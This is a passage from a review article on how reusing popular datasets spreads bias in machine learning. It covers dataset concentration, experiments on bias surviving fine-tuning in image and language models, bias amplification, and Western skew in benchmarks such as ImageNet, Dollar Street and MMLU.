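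New labels can reduce a dataset's bias by correcting old mistakes or replacing a poor category, but they can't add people or places missing from the images. A team could relabel every vehicle in Cityscapes more accurately, but the dataset would still contain no minibuses from Lagos. A team that imports a dataset unchanged also takes over its old categories, which may not suit the team's purpose.

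For some tasks, the labels hardly matter. A program trained on ImageNet to generate pictures learns what pictures look like, so a shortage of Indian wedding photos affects it regardless of the labels.

Koch and colleagues measured how often dataset reuse gives a bias the chance to spread, but not how often it spreads. They also credit the sharing of datasets between tasks with much of the field's progress on methods.

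### Twelve institutions

In the third analysis, datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western universities and companies, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. With a looser definition of a use, nine institutions accounted for more than half, including Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The Gini coefficient across institutions was above 0.80 in the most recent years.

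The researchers assigned each dataset to the institution of its last listed author, so a joint project counts for only one institution. This probably exaggerates the concentration somewhat but seems unlikely to account for most of it.

So a small group of teams made choices, such as which websites to search and which categories to include, that thousands of others inherited. Nobody has shown that datasets from these institutions are more biased than the rest. But if a team at one of them overlooks brides who don't wear white, the mistake will reach far more people than it would from a less widely used dataset.

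### Why researchers reuse datasets

The most obvious reason to reuse a dataset is to compare methods. According to Koch and colleagues, American government funders introduced benchmarks to the field after the 1980s, when enthusiasm for AI had collapsed and they wanted a better idea of what their grants were achieving. Shared benchmarks also let researchers judge a new method within days, without waiting for journals or agreeing on a theory.

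Cost matters too, and some data, such as hospital records or recordings from self-driving cars, are available to only a few institutions. Landau and Kiryati (2019), in *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research*, note that researchers in their field have been called "data starved" because of privacy law, commercial interests and the shortage of doctors with time to help. A public dataset lets a small university take part in research it could not otherwise afford. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) adds that public datasets let researchers concentrate on methods and make it easier for others to check their results.

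Researchers also choose datasets they can get easily. Popular datasets are easy to find and download from repositories such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and UCI, which *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) lists among the most widely used. Many others are hard to obtain. In *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) requested 35 datasets on student learning whose owners had offered to share them. They never received 17 of them, mostly because nobody replied.

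The situation is similar for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) tried to trace about 270 datasets from the research literature and found working links for only 154. Many of the others belonged to companies that had never released them.

Peer reviewers may also influence which datasets researchers use. Koch and colleagues cite complaints that a paper needs a record score on a well-known benchmark to be accepted, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that pressure from the research community plays a substantial part in the choice of tests. Landau and Kiryati suspected that reviewers also expect ever larger datasets. They examined 907 papers from a leading medical imaging conference and found that the median dataset grew three- to tenfold between 2011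 and 2018, depending on the type of scan. This fits their suspicion, but the spread of methods that need more data would also have made datasets larger.

At that conference, papers that used public data also received roughly 60% more citations a year than papers that used only private data, even after *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* controlled for free access to the paper and its code.

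These are good reasons to reuse an existing dataset, but they don't show that a particular one suits the research question. *FINALLY* (2026) cites a check of all 58 full papers at the main conference on recommender systems in 2024, which found that only eight explained why their datasets were suitable. The other teams may have had reasons they didn't write down, or many of them may have chosen a dataset because everyone else had.

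### What popular datasets have in common

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used a later copy of the Papers With Code data in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They found that the top 5% of vision datasets had as many papers as the other 95% combined, and that the top 10% of language datasets had as many as the other 90%.

Part of this gap is due to age, since older datasets have had longer to gain users. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets with first results in 2018, use was still uneven, but much less so. The top 21% in vision and 22% in language were used as much as the rest combined.

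They also compared 20 popular datasets from that year with 20 unpopular ones. A public leaderboard (a ranked list of scores) existed for 35% of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top university or company, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. The popular datasets were typically used for two types of task, and the unpopular ones for one. This may be partly a result of popularity, since a dataset with more users is more likely to be used for a second type of task.

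Ott and colleagues recommend versatile benchmarks that others can repurpose for many tasks, while Koch and colleagues prefer datasets made for a particular context. A versatile dataset gives its makers a reason to spend money on quality, because many people will benefit, but any remaining fault will also affect many people. Ott and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that fewer benchmarks with better quality checks might be preferable to many neglected ones.

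From a sample of 365 papers, they also estimated that the Papers With Code catalogue had captured only about a third of record-breaking results, which is another reason to use it with caution. The estimate is rough because only 14 of the sampled papers contained such a result.

### Newer counts in particular fields

Reliance on a few datasets seems to be common, but it varies considerably by field. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers using public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, which was recorded from a car driving in and around one German city, Karlsruhe.

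Mancino and colleagues counted 1,497 uses of datasets in 517 papers on recommender systems. About a quarter of the uses involved films, most often through a family of datasets called MovieLens. However, 46.1% of the datasets appeared in only one paper. MovieLens is also the usual choice for research on federated recommendation, in which a program learns from people's behaviour without gathering their data in one place. Researchers adapted MovieLens for this work because they had few datasets made for the purpose. The 517 papers came from the reference lists of eleven well-cited reviews, so they may be more conventional than the field as a whole.

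Research on learning and teaching often reuses data but depends less on a few datasets. Švábenský and colleagues read 1,125 papers from three conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found 172 open datasets. Papers had taken 67.4% of these from an earlier source, but 132 of the 172 appeared in only one paper, and the most popular appeared in 12. The survey left out private data. More of the open datasets came from the United States than from all other countries combined, so using many datasets had not made the data geographically varied.

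For neuromorphic engineering, Cohen and Marcireau found 423 datasets and used citations as a rough measure of use. The median paper cited only one dataset. The Gini coefficient of the year's citations reached 0.65 in 2025, its highest yet. This isn't comparable with the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found, because Cohen and Marcireau included datasets that nobody cited that year, which raises the coefficient, and because people can cite a dataset without using it. They also note that 0.65 is close to the figure for scientific citations in general, so some of the concentration may reflect a general habit of citing what others have cited.

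### Downloads from Hugging Face

The most recent figures that cover many fields come from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) collected information on 554,300 datasets there on 1 December 2025. The most downloaded 1%, or 5,543 datasets, accounted for 87.3% of all downloads up to that date and 81.7% of those in November 2025.

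An earlier count found the same pattern, with most datasets getting few downloads. Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues report in *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) that 83% of the datasets on Hugging Face had fewer than 100 downloads in 2024, as did 87% of those on Zenodo, a general research-data repository that CERN helps to run.

Downloads are a weaker measure than published uses because one program may download the same dataset every time it runs. Many of the half a million uploads are also probably tests, copies or private projects. Still, 5,543 datasets is more than Papers With Code had in total in 2021. The figures confirm that a small share of datasets gets most of the attention, but they can't show whether researchers have fewer real choices than before. None of the newer counts repeated the comparison between a dataset's original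 task and its later ones, so it is also unclear whether borrowing is more or less common than in 2020.

The popular datasets clearly resemble each other in language. Wilson and colleagues found that English-only datasets accounted for 79% of all downloads and 68% of those in November 2025. About 18% of the world's people speak English. The lower figure for November may be a sign of change, but much of the difference went to multilingual datasets that also include English.

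All these counts probably miss a good deal of reuse because they identify datasets by name. *Dataset Collections* (2026) compared the contents of public 3D medical scans and found that many datasets with different names share material. Datasets used to fine-tune language models are also often derived from the same earlier datasets. The counts can also miss people who reuse ImageNet only through a model pretrained on it.

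## Do the biases of a pretraining dataset survive training on a new task?

Suppose an entomologist wants a program that tells ten kinds of beetle apart, but has only a few hundred photographs. She will probably download a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on her photographs. If a bias of the pretrained model persists after fine-tuning, this is called bias transfer.

The biases of a pretraining dataset sometimes survive training on a new task. The best-known experiments on images seem to contradict each other, probably largely because only some of them used new data containing the feature that the pretrained model wrongly relied on.

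### Why a bias could survive

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a linear model. The model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, the model might have two features with weights 2 and 3, where the second feature measures how much yellow is in the corner of a picture.

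Fine-tuning adjusts the weights one example at a time. Let *w* be the weights, *x* the input, *y* the correct label (0 or 1), σ the function that turns the sum into a probability, and η a small step size. Each step replaces *w* with

*w* − η(σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*)*x*.

The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error, so every step moves the weights along the direction of *x*. Suppose no picture in the new data has any yellow in the corner, so the second coordinate is always 0. For the input (1, 0) with the label 0, the sum is 2 and the probability is 0.88. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move from (2, 3) to (1.56, 3). Further steps will keep changing the first weight, but the second will stay at 3. The fine-tuned model could classify every picture in its own test set correctly and still react to a yellow corner as strongly as before.

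The same holds with more features. Training can change the weights only within the span of the new data, which is the set of directions formed by adding multiples of the new examples. A colour photograph of ordinary size contains more than 100,000 numbers, so a few hundred photographs leave most directions outside the span.

Real image classifiers have many layers, and retraining an early layer changes what the later ones receive. A dependence on a feature can therefore weaken even if the feature never appears in the new data. Developers also often shrink all the weights slightly at every training step, which would gradually reduce the weight of 3. A bias could still survive in the way described above, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

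### Yellow squares, dogs and old men

Salman and colleagues first tested a bias they had created by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures. They pretrained a model on the altered dataset and fine-tuned it on other datasets that contained no squares. When they then added the square to test pictures that the model had classified correctly, its answers became wrong more often than those of a model pretrained on the original ImageNet.

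They fine-tuned models in two ways. Retraining only the last layer keeps the features learned in pretraining and changes how the model combines them into an answer. Retraining the whole network can change the features as well. The square still affected the models after either kind of fine-tuning, but less after whole-network retraining. Most of these tests used one small network, ResNet-18. After whole-network retraining, the square affected the other designs they tried less than it affected ResNet-18.

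Adding the square to more dog images made the original model more sensitive to it, but the share of dog images with the square did not predict how sensitive the fine-tuned model would be. Even a small share was enough to make the fine-tuned model sensitive to the square. If natural biases behave the same way, removing most of a misleading pattern from a pretraining dataset may help less than one would hope.

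Yellow squares are unlikely to appear in real data, so the team also tested two biases made from ordinary photographs. From COCO they selected pictures in which dogs appeared with people and cats did not. They fine-tuned a model pretrained on these pictures on 485 cats and 485 dogs, all without people, but the presence of a person still influenced its answers. From CelebA they selected 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, and only 1,000 each of young men and old women. A model pretrained to tell old faces from young ones on this set still associated men with old age after fine-tuning on new faces balanced by age.

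Both selections exaggerated the bias on purpose, but the last experiments used ImageNet as it is. A model pretrained on ImageNet tends to classify a picture as "tennis ball" if a yellow circle is pasted onto it, and as "chainlink fence" if a pattern of chains is added. The researchers fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories that include neither tennis balls nor fences. When they pasted the circles or chains onto CIFAR-10's test pictures, the model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories. The predictions of models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch barely changed.

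| Bias in the pretraining data | New data | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares on dogs | No squares | Survived | Survived, but weaker |
| Yellow squares on dogs | Squares spread randomly over all categories | Partly survived | Removed |
| Dogs shown with people | Cats and dogs without people | Survived | Survived |
| Old men and young women | Women only, half of them old | Survived | Survived |
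| Old men and young women | Equal numbers of men and women, half of each old | Survived | Survived |
| ImageNet's tennis-ball and fence cues | CIFAR-10 | Survived | Survived |

The CIFAR-10 result is the most relevant to ordinary reuse because nobody had tampered with ImageNet. It is weaker evidence of harm because it relies on images with chains pasted across them, which are rare in real use.

### How a few hundred new pictures can undo it

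Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one model to tell men from women, so that its features contained a lot of information about gender. For comparison, they pretrained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of all four models on 1,024 pictures to recognise 11 other attributes in CelebA, such as earrings.

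Bias was measured as the gap between women and men in false positives, such as detecting earrings on someone who isn't wearing any. For 7 of the 11 attributes, the model pretrained on gender was no more biased than the most biased of the three comparison models. It was more biased than all three for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Biased pretraining mattered more when the attribute was strongly associated with one gender in the new data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were fewer pictures to train on. The gap between the biased model and the comparison model closed at about 512 pictures for earrings, but at about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are faint. A model trained from scratch was fairer than either, but less accurate until it was trained on all of CelebA's roughly 130,000 training pictures.

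The researchers then asked whether someone with a small dataset could keep a pretrained model's accuracy without its bias. In their experiment, women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. MoCo, a popular pretrained model, had the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, but its false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30% in the fine-tuning pictures, but not in the test pictures, cut this gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85.

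Raising the share this way means collecting more pictures of the right kind. Giving extra weight to existing pictures also worked, though less well. The gap was 34 points at a weighted share of 30% and 17 points at 40%.

Wang and Russakovsky also tested representation bias, using the Dollar Street photographs of homes around the world. They took one model pretrained on ImageNet and another pretrained on GeoDE, whose makers deliberately gathered pictures from many regions. They fine-tuned both on 128 pictures, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO. On other Dollar Street pictures, the GeoDE model was right 13.1% of the time and the ImageNet model 8.4%. When 20% of the fine-tuning pictures came from Dollar Street, the ImageNet model reached 21.7%.

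Adding about 13 more photographs from the right kind of home improved accuracy more than replacing the whole pretraining dataset did. However, all these accuracies are poor, and the GeoDE model would presumably have improved with the extra photographs too.

### Why the two studies differ

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the difference is probably due to the layers that Salman and colleagues froze. This explains some of the difference, since retraining the whole network weakened the effect of the yellow square, and removed the effect completely when the new data contained squares at random.

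But it can't be the whole explanation, because several biases also survived retraining of the whole network. The fence cue was still there after training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, more than ten times as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for the bags-under-the-eyes task.

The linear argument suggests another reason. CelebA shows men and women both with and without bags under their eyes, so the fine-tuning pictures contain evidence of how well gender predicts the label. CIFAR-10 has no fence category and presumably few fences, so almost nothing in it would correct the model's reaction to them. On this view, fine-tuning can overwrite a bias if the new data contain the misleading feature in fair proportions, but adding more pictures without that feature won't change how the model reacts to it.

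In one exception, the association between men and old age survived retraining of the whole network on 10,000 faces, split equally between men and women. This may be because the model had been pretrained on the same task, telling old faces from young ones, and so started with features that already mixed age with gender. Wang and Russakovsky's model had learned to recognise gender but still had to learn to recognise earrings. Neither study tested this explanation.

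The entomologist can therefore correct biases she knows about by choosing her pictures. If she suspects the model confuses beetles with the leaves they sit on, she can photograph every kind of beetle on every kind of leaf. She can't do this for a cue she has never thought of, and a cue that is absent from her pictures won't show up in her test score either.

### Text classifiers built on pretrained models

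Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about language models in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model, for two tasks. One was predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was finding toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

The fine-tuned model recognised male surgeons as surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones. To test whether this came from pretraining, the team added random noise to RoBERTa's representations of words before fine-tuning, used an algorithm to remove gender from them, or skipped pretraining altogether. These changes didn't make much difference in the occupation task. Across occupations, the biases of a model with no pretraining had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model.

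The fine-tuning data predicted the fine-tuned model's bias much better than the pretrained model's own gender bias did. An occupation with a 10% higher share of women's biographies had a 6.5% higher ratio of women's to men's accuracy. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Balancing the fine-tuning data didn't help, even though those data seem to be the main source of the bias. Removing biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women hardly changed the pattern. In the toxicity task, even after every comment containing words such as "gay" was deleted from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, while a model without pretraining no longer did. RoBERTa had probably learned the association from web text that used the word as an insult, and nothing in the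 new data contradicted it.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this with BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa. They too found that balancing the pronouns had no effect. But the pretrained model's bias fell for every occupation when they removed the 75 common words most closely related to "he" and "she" from the biographies. So the biographies had been revealing gender through other words, and including equal numbers of men and women doesn't change those words.

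Both studies used far more fine-tuning data than most people have. It isn't surprising that fine-tuning on 400,000 biographies outweighed pretraining. For someone with 500 examples, the studies are weaker evidence that the pretrained model doesn't matter.

There is also evidence that bias mitigation can survive further training. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned it on new posts from the same collection without the penalty. When tested on harmless newspaper sentences that mention such groups, the model correctly left 81.4% unflagged, compared with 75.4% for a model never trained with the penalty. Applying the penalty in the last round of training worked better, at 84.1%. The researchers report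 that the benefit also carried over to other datasets and tasks.

The results of Jin and colleagues don't really contradict those of Steed and colleagues, who tried to remove gender bias before fine-tuning by changing only the model's representations of single words. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole model on a closely related task, which probably changes it more deeply.

### Chatbots and their base models

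BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and people now use language models differently. Developers pretrain a large base model, then train it on examples of instructions and good answers (instruction tuning), and often on people's preferences. Most users never fine-tune the resulting model. They type a request (a prompt), which doesn't change the model's weights.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon on 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to say which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured the gap between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female, then averaged the sizes of these gaps.

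Instruction tuning reduced the average gap from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral, and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. The pattern across occupations barely changed, with before-and-after correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Biases measured directly from a model's probabilities also correlated with those in its answers to prompts, at 0.94 or higher for gender. The correlation was weaker for some other traits, such as nationality, where it could be as low as 0.42.

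These correlations would be just as high if a model halved every gap. In the largest Llama model, the average gap was 22.0% when measured from probabilities and 9.9% with an ordinary prompt, although the pattern stayed nearly the same. The pattern also resembles American employment statistics, so a model might learn it from instruction data even if pretraining had not supplied it. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause.

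Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) come closer to showing cause in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of the two instruction datasets that developers had used for them. They repeated each combination three times and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Biases that come from pretraining should be similar in models that share a pretrained base, while biases that come from instruction data should be similar in models that share a dataset.

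The models' biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. The researchers measured how well each way of grouping the models fitted their biases, on a scale where 1 would mean perfectly separate groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

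Even the best of these scores is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 differ in both design and pretraining data, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Most of the 32 biases are errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality", though they include stereotyping. The result makes it likely that social biases have similar origins but doesn't establish it.

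OLMo's developers publish copies of its newer versions from each stage of training, so researchers can see when a bias appears. The results differ by bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested how these copies rated job applicants and found that age bias grew markedly during instruction tuning, then stayed about the same. A small effect for Black applicants in the base model almost disappeared. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that its overall measure of bias roughly doubled with instruction tuning, to 35.8%, and reached 51.5% by the end of training. Part of the bias was present after pretraining and stayed near its original level through later training.

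Later training can add biases as well as reduce them, and it may also hide them. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews studies in which instruction-tuned models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned someone's race, but a good deal when the person wrote in African American English. Training a model to avoid prejudiced responses to the word "Black" does not necessarily remove the underlying association.

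Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that developers rely too much on late repairs. One of their cases is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men for "CEO" until the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to people's prompts. This changed the pictures but not the model. The criticism is fair, but such a repair may be enough for someone who only wants varied pictures of chief executives, though it doesn't help someone who builds something else from the same model.

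### Programs built on CLIP

CLIP, which matches pictures with texts, is now a common starting point for programs that describe pictures or answer questions about them. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of pretraining data predicted how biased a model was. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that these biases reappear when people use such a model without retraining it, for example to search for pictures.

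The effect of further training is less clear. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten CLIP models that were about equally accurate but differed in bias. They connected each one to the same language model and trained only the small network that links the two. They then compared each CLIP model's bias with that of the combined model in 28 ways, covering gender, skin tone and ethnicity. The strongest correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant.

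Their explanation is that the linking network has to translate each CLIP model's output into the form the language model takes as input, which makes the ten programs more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the CLIP models was 0.940 before this training and 0.994 after.

This is surprising given the yellow-square results, in which freezing most of a network helped a bias to survive. The method's limits may partly explain it. With only ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Correlations also can't detect a bias that all ten models share. If every CLIP model associated women with kitchens to the same degree and passed this on in full, the correlation would not reveal it.

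Measuring the bias of a CLIP model is also difficult. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole test collection had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars.

### Do models make a bias worse?

A model can exaggerate the bias in its data as well as keep it, which researchers call bias amplification. The standard example is from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). In the training pictures, 67% of the people cooking were women. When the model labelled new pictures, it labelled 84% of the cooks as women.

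A model can exaggerate the majority in its training data without any prejudice in its design. Suppose two thirds of the cooks in a dataset are women. When a picture doesn't show clearly whether a cook is a man or a woman, the best guess is "woman", which will be right two times out of three. A model that guesses this way every time will label all the unclear cooks as women. The harder the pictures are, the more a model trained for accuracy will exaggerate the majority.

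However, some apparent amplification comes from how the comparison is made. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the pictures that Stable Diffusion generates for various occupations with the pictures in its training data. The model seemed to amplify gender bias considerably. But training captions often mention a person's gender, and their prompts did not. When they made the comparison using training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts, most of the amplification disappeared.

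In the LAION-400M audit by Girrbach and colleagues, counts in the data predicted 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias between words, yet Stable Diffusion drew mainly men even for many words that appeared mostly with women. The way people write captions may help to explain this. If they write "female engineer" for a woman but just "engineer" for a man, a prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions of men. Whatever the cause, the user who types that prompt still gets a picture of a man.

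*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a study from the same year in which Thaler and colleagues compared an OLMo model with Dolma, the text it was pretrained on. The base model's associations between gender and occupation were stronger than those in the text. Instruction tuning made the representation of men and women somewhat more equal but preserved the stereotypes about who does which job. Such amplification would matter more if other developers trained models on this model's output.

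Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues more broadly that choices about the model affect whom its errors fall on, even when the data stay the same. For example, developers often compress a model so that it fits on a phone. This may hardly lower average accuracy, but the loss tends to be concentrated on rare kinds of example, which may include the groups that the dataset already neglected. So someone who reuses a skewed dataset can make its effects worse by shrinking the model, and a test that reports only average accuracy won't reveal the damage.

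## What happens when a biased dataset becomes the test of progress?

A dataset can influence models that nobody trained on it, because researchers also use datasets to choose between models. A method with a record score on a famous benchmark is easier to publish, so other teams copy it and companies build products on it. If the benchmark contains few examples of some group, the top-scoring models may work badly for that group.

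Suppose that two models have these accuracies:

| | Majority | Minority | Test with 10% minority | Test with 50% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Model 2 | 92% | 85% | 91.3% | 88.5% |

On the first test, Model 1 scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 and wins by 1.2 points. On the second, Model 2 wins by 6 points. Model 2 takes the lead once the minority makes up more than a sixth of the test, because at exactly a sixth, its 15-point lead on the minority cancels out its 3-point deficit on the rest.

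Neither mix is the correct one. If the minority is 10% of the people the model will serve, Model 1 makes fewer mistakes in total but gets 30% of the minority wrong. A reader who sees only the overall scores, 92.5 and 91.3, won't know there is a choice to make.

### Training on English captions

Something similar has happened with models that match pictures to captions, whose developers often keep only the pairs with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping captions in all languages and machine-translating them into English. They trained three models of each kind, all versions of SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP.

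| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO (finding a picture's caption) | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |

The English-only models scored higher than the others on ImageNet and COCO, the two benchmarks that researchers report most often, but lower on the three benchmarks that are more international. In one case, English-only training led a model to label Iran's Milad Tower as Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, the gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest homes was 32.5 points for the English-only models and 27.4 for the others.

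Pouget and colleagues find it unsurprising that English filtering became standard, given how prominent ImageNet and COCO are. Their explanation is plausible, though they didn't investigate how other teams decided to filter for English.

Developers may not have to give up much performance on either landmarks or ImageNet. The team trained some models mostly on the translated data and then briefly on English pairs. These models reached 45.9% on landmarks and still scored 70.3% on ImageNet. A team that looked only at ImageNet would have had no reason to try this.

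A test can also look international without being so. Crossmodal-3600 has pictures from 36 language regions with captions by native speakers, yet the two kinds of model did not differ significantly on it when the captions were in English. Its pictures come from Open Images. Many of those from non-Western countries look like tourists' photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

### Has progress on ImageNet reached everyone?

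In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 98 models, from older image classifiers to large versions of CLIP. For each extra point on ImageNet, models typically gained 1.44 points on three standard tests of harder pictures, such as sketches, but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street.

Accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones. The accuracy gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

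The tripling is less serious than it sounds, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap. ResNets, an older family of classifiers, already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Models also got better at recognising objects in African homes, but more slowly. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions, and a model's ImageNet score did not predict the size of its gap.

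Still, years of progress on ImageNet had not closed the gap, even though the researchers could narrow it fairly easily. Retraining the last layer of one model on Dollar Street photographs cut its gap from 17.1 to 5.5 points on other photographs from the same collection. Some of that reduction may come from learning Dollar Street's labeling conventions. The gap on GeoDE also fell, from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which is better evidence because the retraining used no GeoDE pictures.

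In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested whether far more data would help. They trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs of pictures and text from the web, using the same amount of computing each time. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the usual Western-oriented tests. The largest model's error rate on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%.

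Scores on tests of cultural diversity improved significantly, but mostly for guessing where a photograph came from. On Dollar Street, the largest model's error rate fell from 59.1% to 53.7% for that task, but only from 48.6% to 47.4% for recognising the objects in the photographs. A company that judged the extra 90 billion pairs by ImageNet and COCO would probably decide they weren't worth collecting.

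Wang and colleagues also report that the extra data reduced gaps between groups. This holds for the regions in GeoDE, where the gap shrank for all three model sizes, but the gap between rich and poor homes on Dollar Street hardly changed. Across the models, it ranged from 29.8 to 33.0 points with 10 billion pairs and from 29.0 to 32.1 with 100 billion.

### American exam questions in other languages

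MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, became a standard test for language models. The questions are in English, so developers who wanted to test other languages often translated them by machine. The translated questions still included some about American law, so a model's score in Yoruba, a West African language, could depend partly on its knowledge of that subject.

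*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such questions are. At least three people reviewed each of 2,850 questions, 50 from every subject, and judged by majority vote that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels and African culture for 1.1%. All the questions in one subject, on moral dilemmas, ask for answers by the moral standards of the United States.

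The team then ranked 14 language models in each of 42 languages on the whole sample, on the 792 culture-specific questions, and on the 2,058 others. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, the culture-specific questions produced an average of 5.7 changes of rank per language, and the others produced 3.4. Most models moved by only one or two places.

Culture may explain less of this difference than it seems to. The questions that weren't culture-specific made up 72% of the whole sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one more closely. More than half of the culture-specific questions were from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the others, so a model that was good at history might rise in the culture-specific ranking regardless of which country the history was about. However, Singh and colleagues report that the culture-specific rankings were also less stable in a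 smaller version of the test with 200 questions of each kind, which removes the difference in size.

A high score on the culture-specific questions also mostly shows that a model knows about the United States. Local questions would be a better test of whether a model suits Yoruba speakers. Singh and colleagues point to INCLUDE, a benchmark built from local exams in 44 languages.

The translations also caused problems. Professional translators changed 38.5% of the machine-translated questions in the sample. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, did much better on the machine-translated questions than on the human-translated ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned languages like Yoruba largely from machine translations. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well they handle Yoruba as people write it.

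### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers usually treat the labels in a test set as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the test labels of ten popular datasets. They used a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious labels, then showed the flagged examples (or a sample of them, for the two largest datasets) to five online workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

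On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. For ImageNet it was nearly 6%, but experts also checked some pictures that the method had not flagged, and their answers suggest a figure closer to 20%. Many of the extra errors were pictures that deserved two labels.

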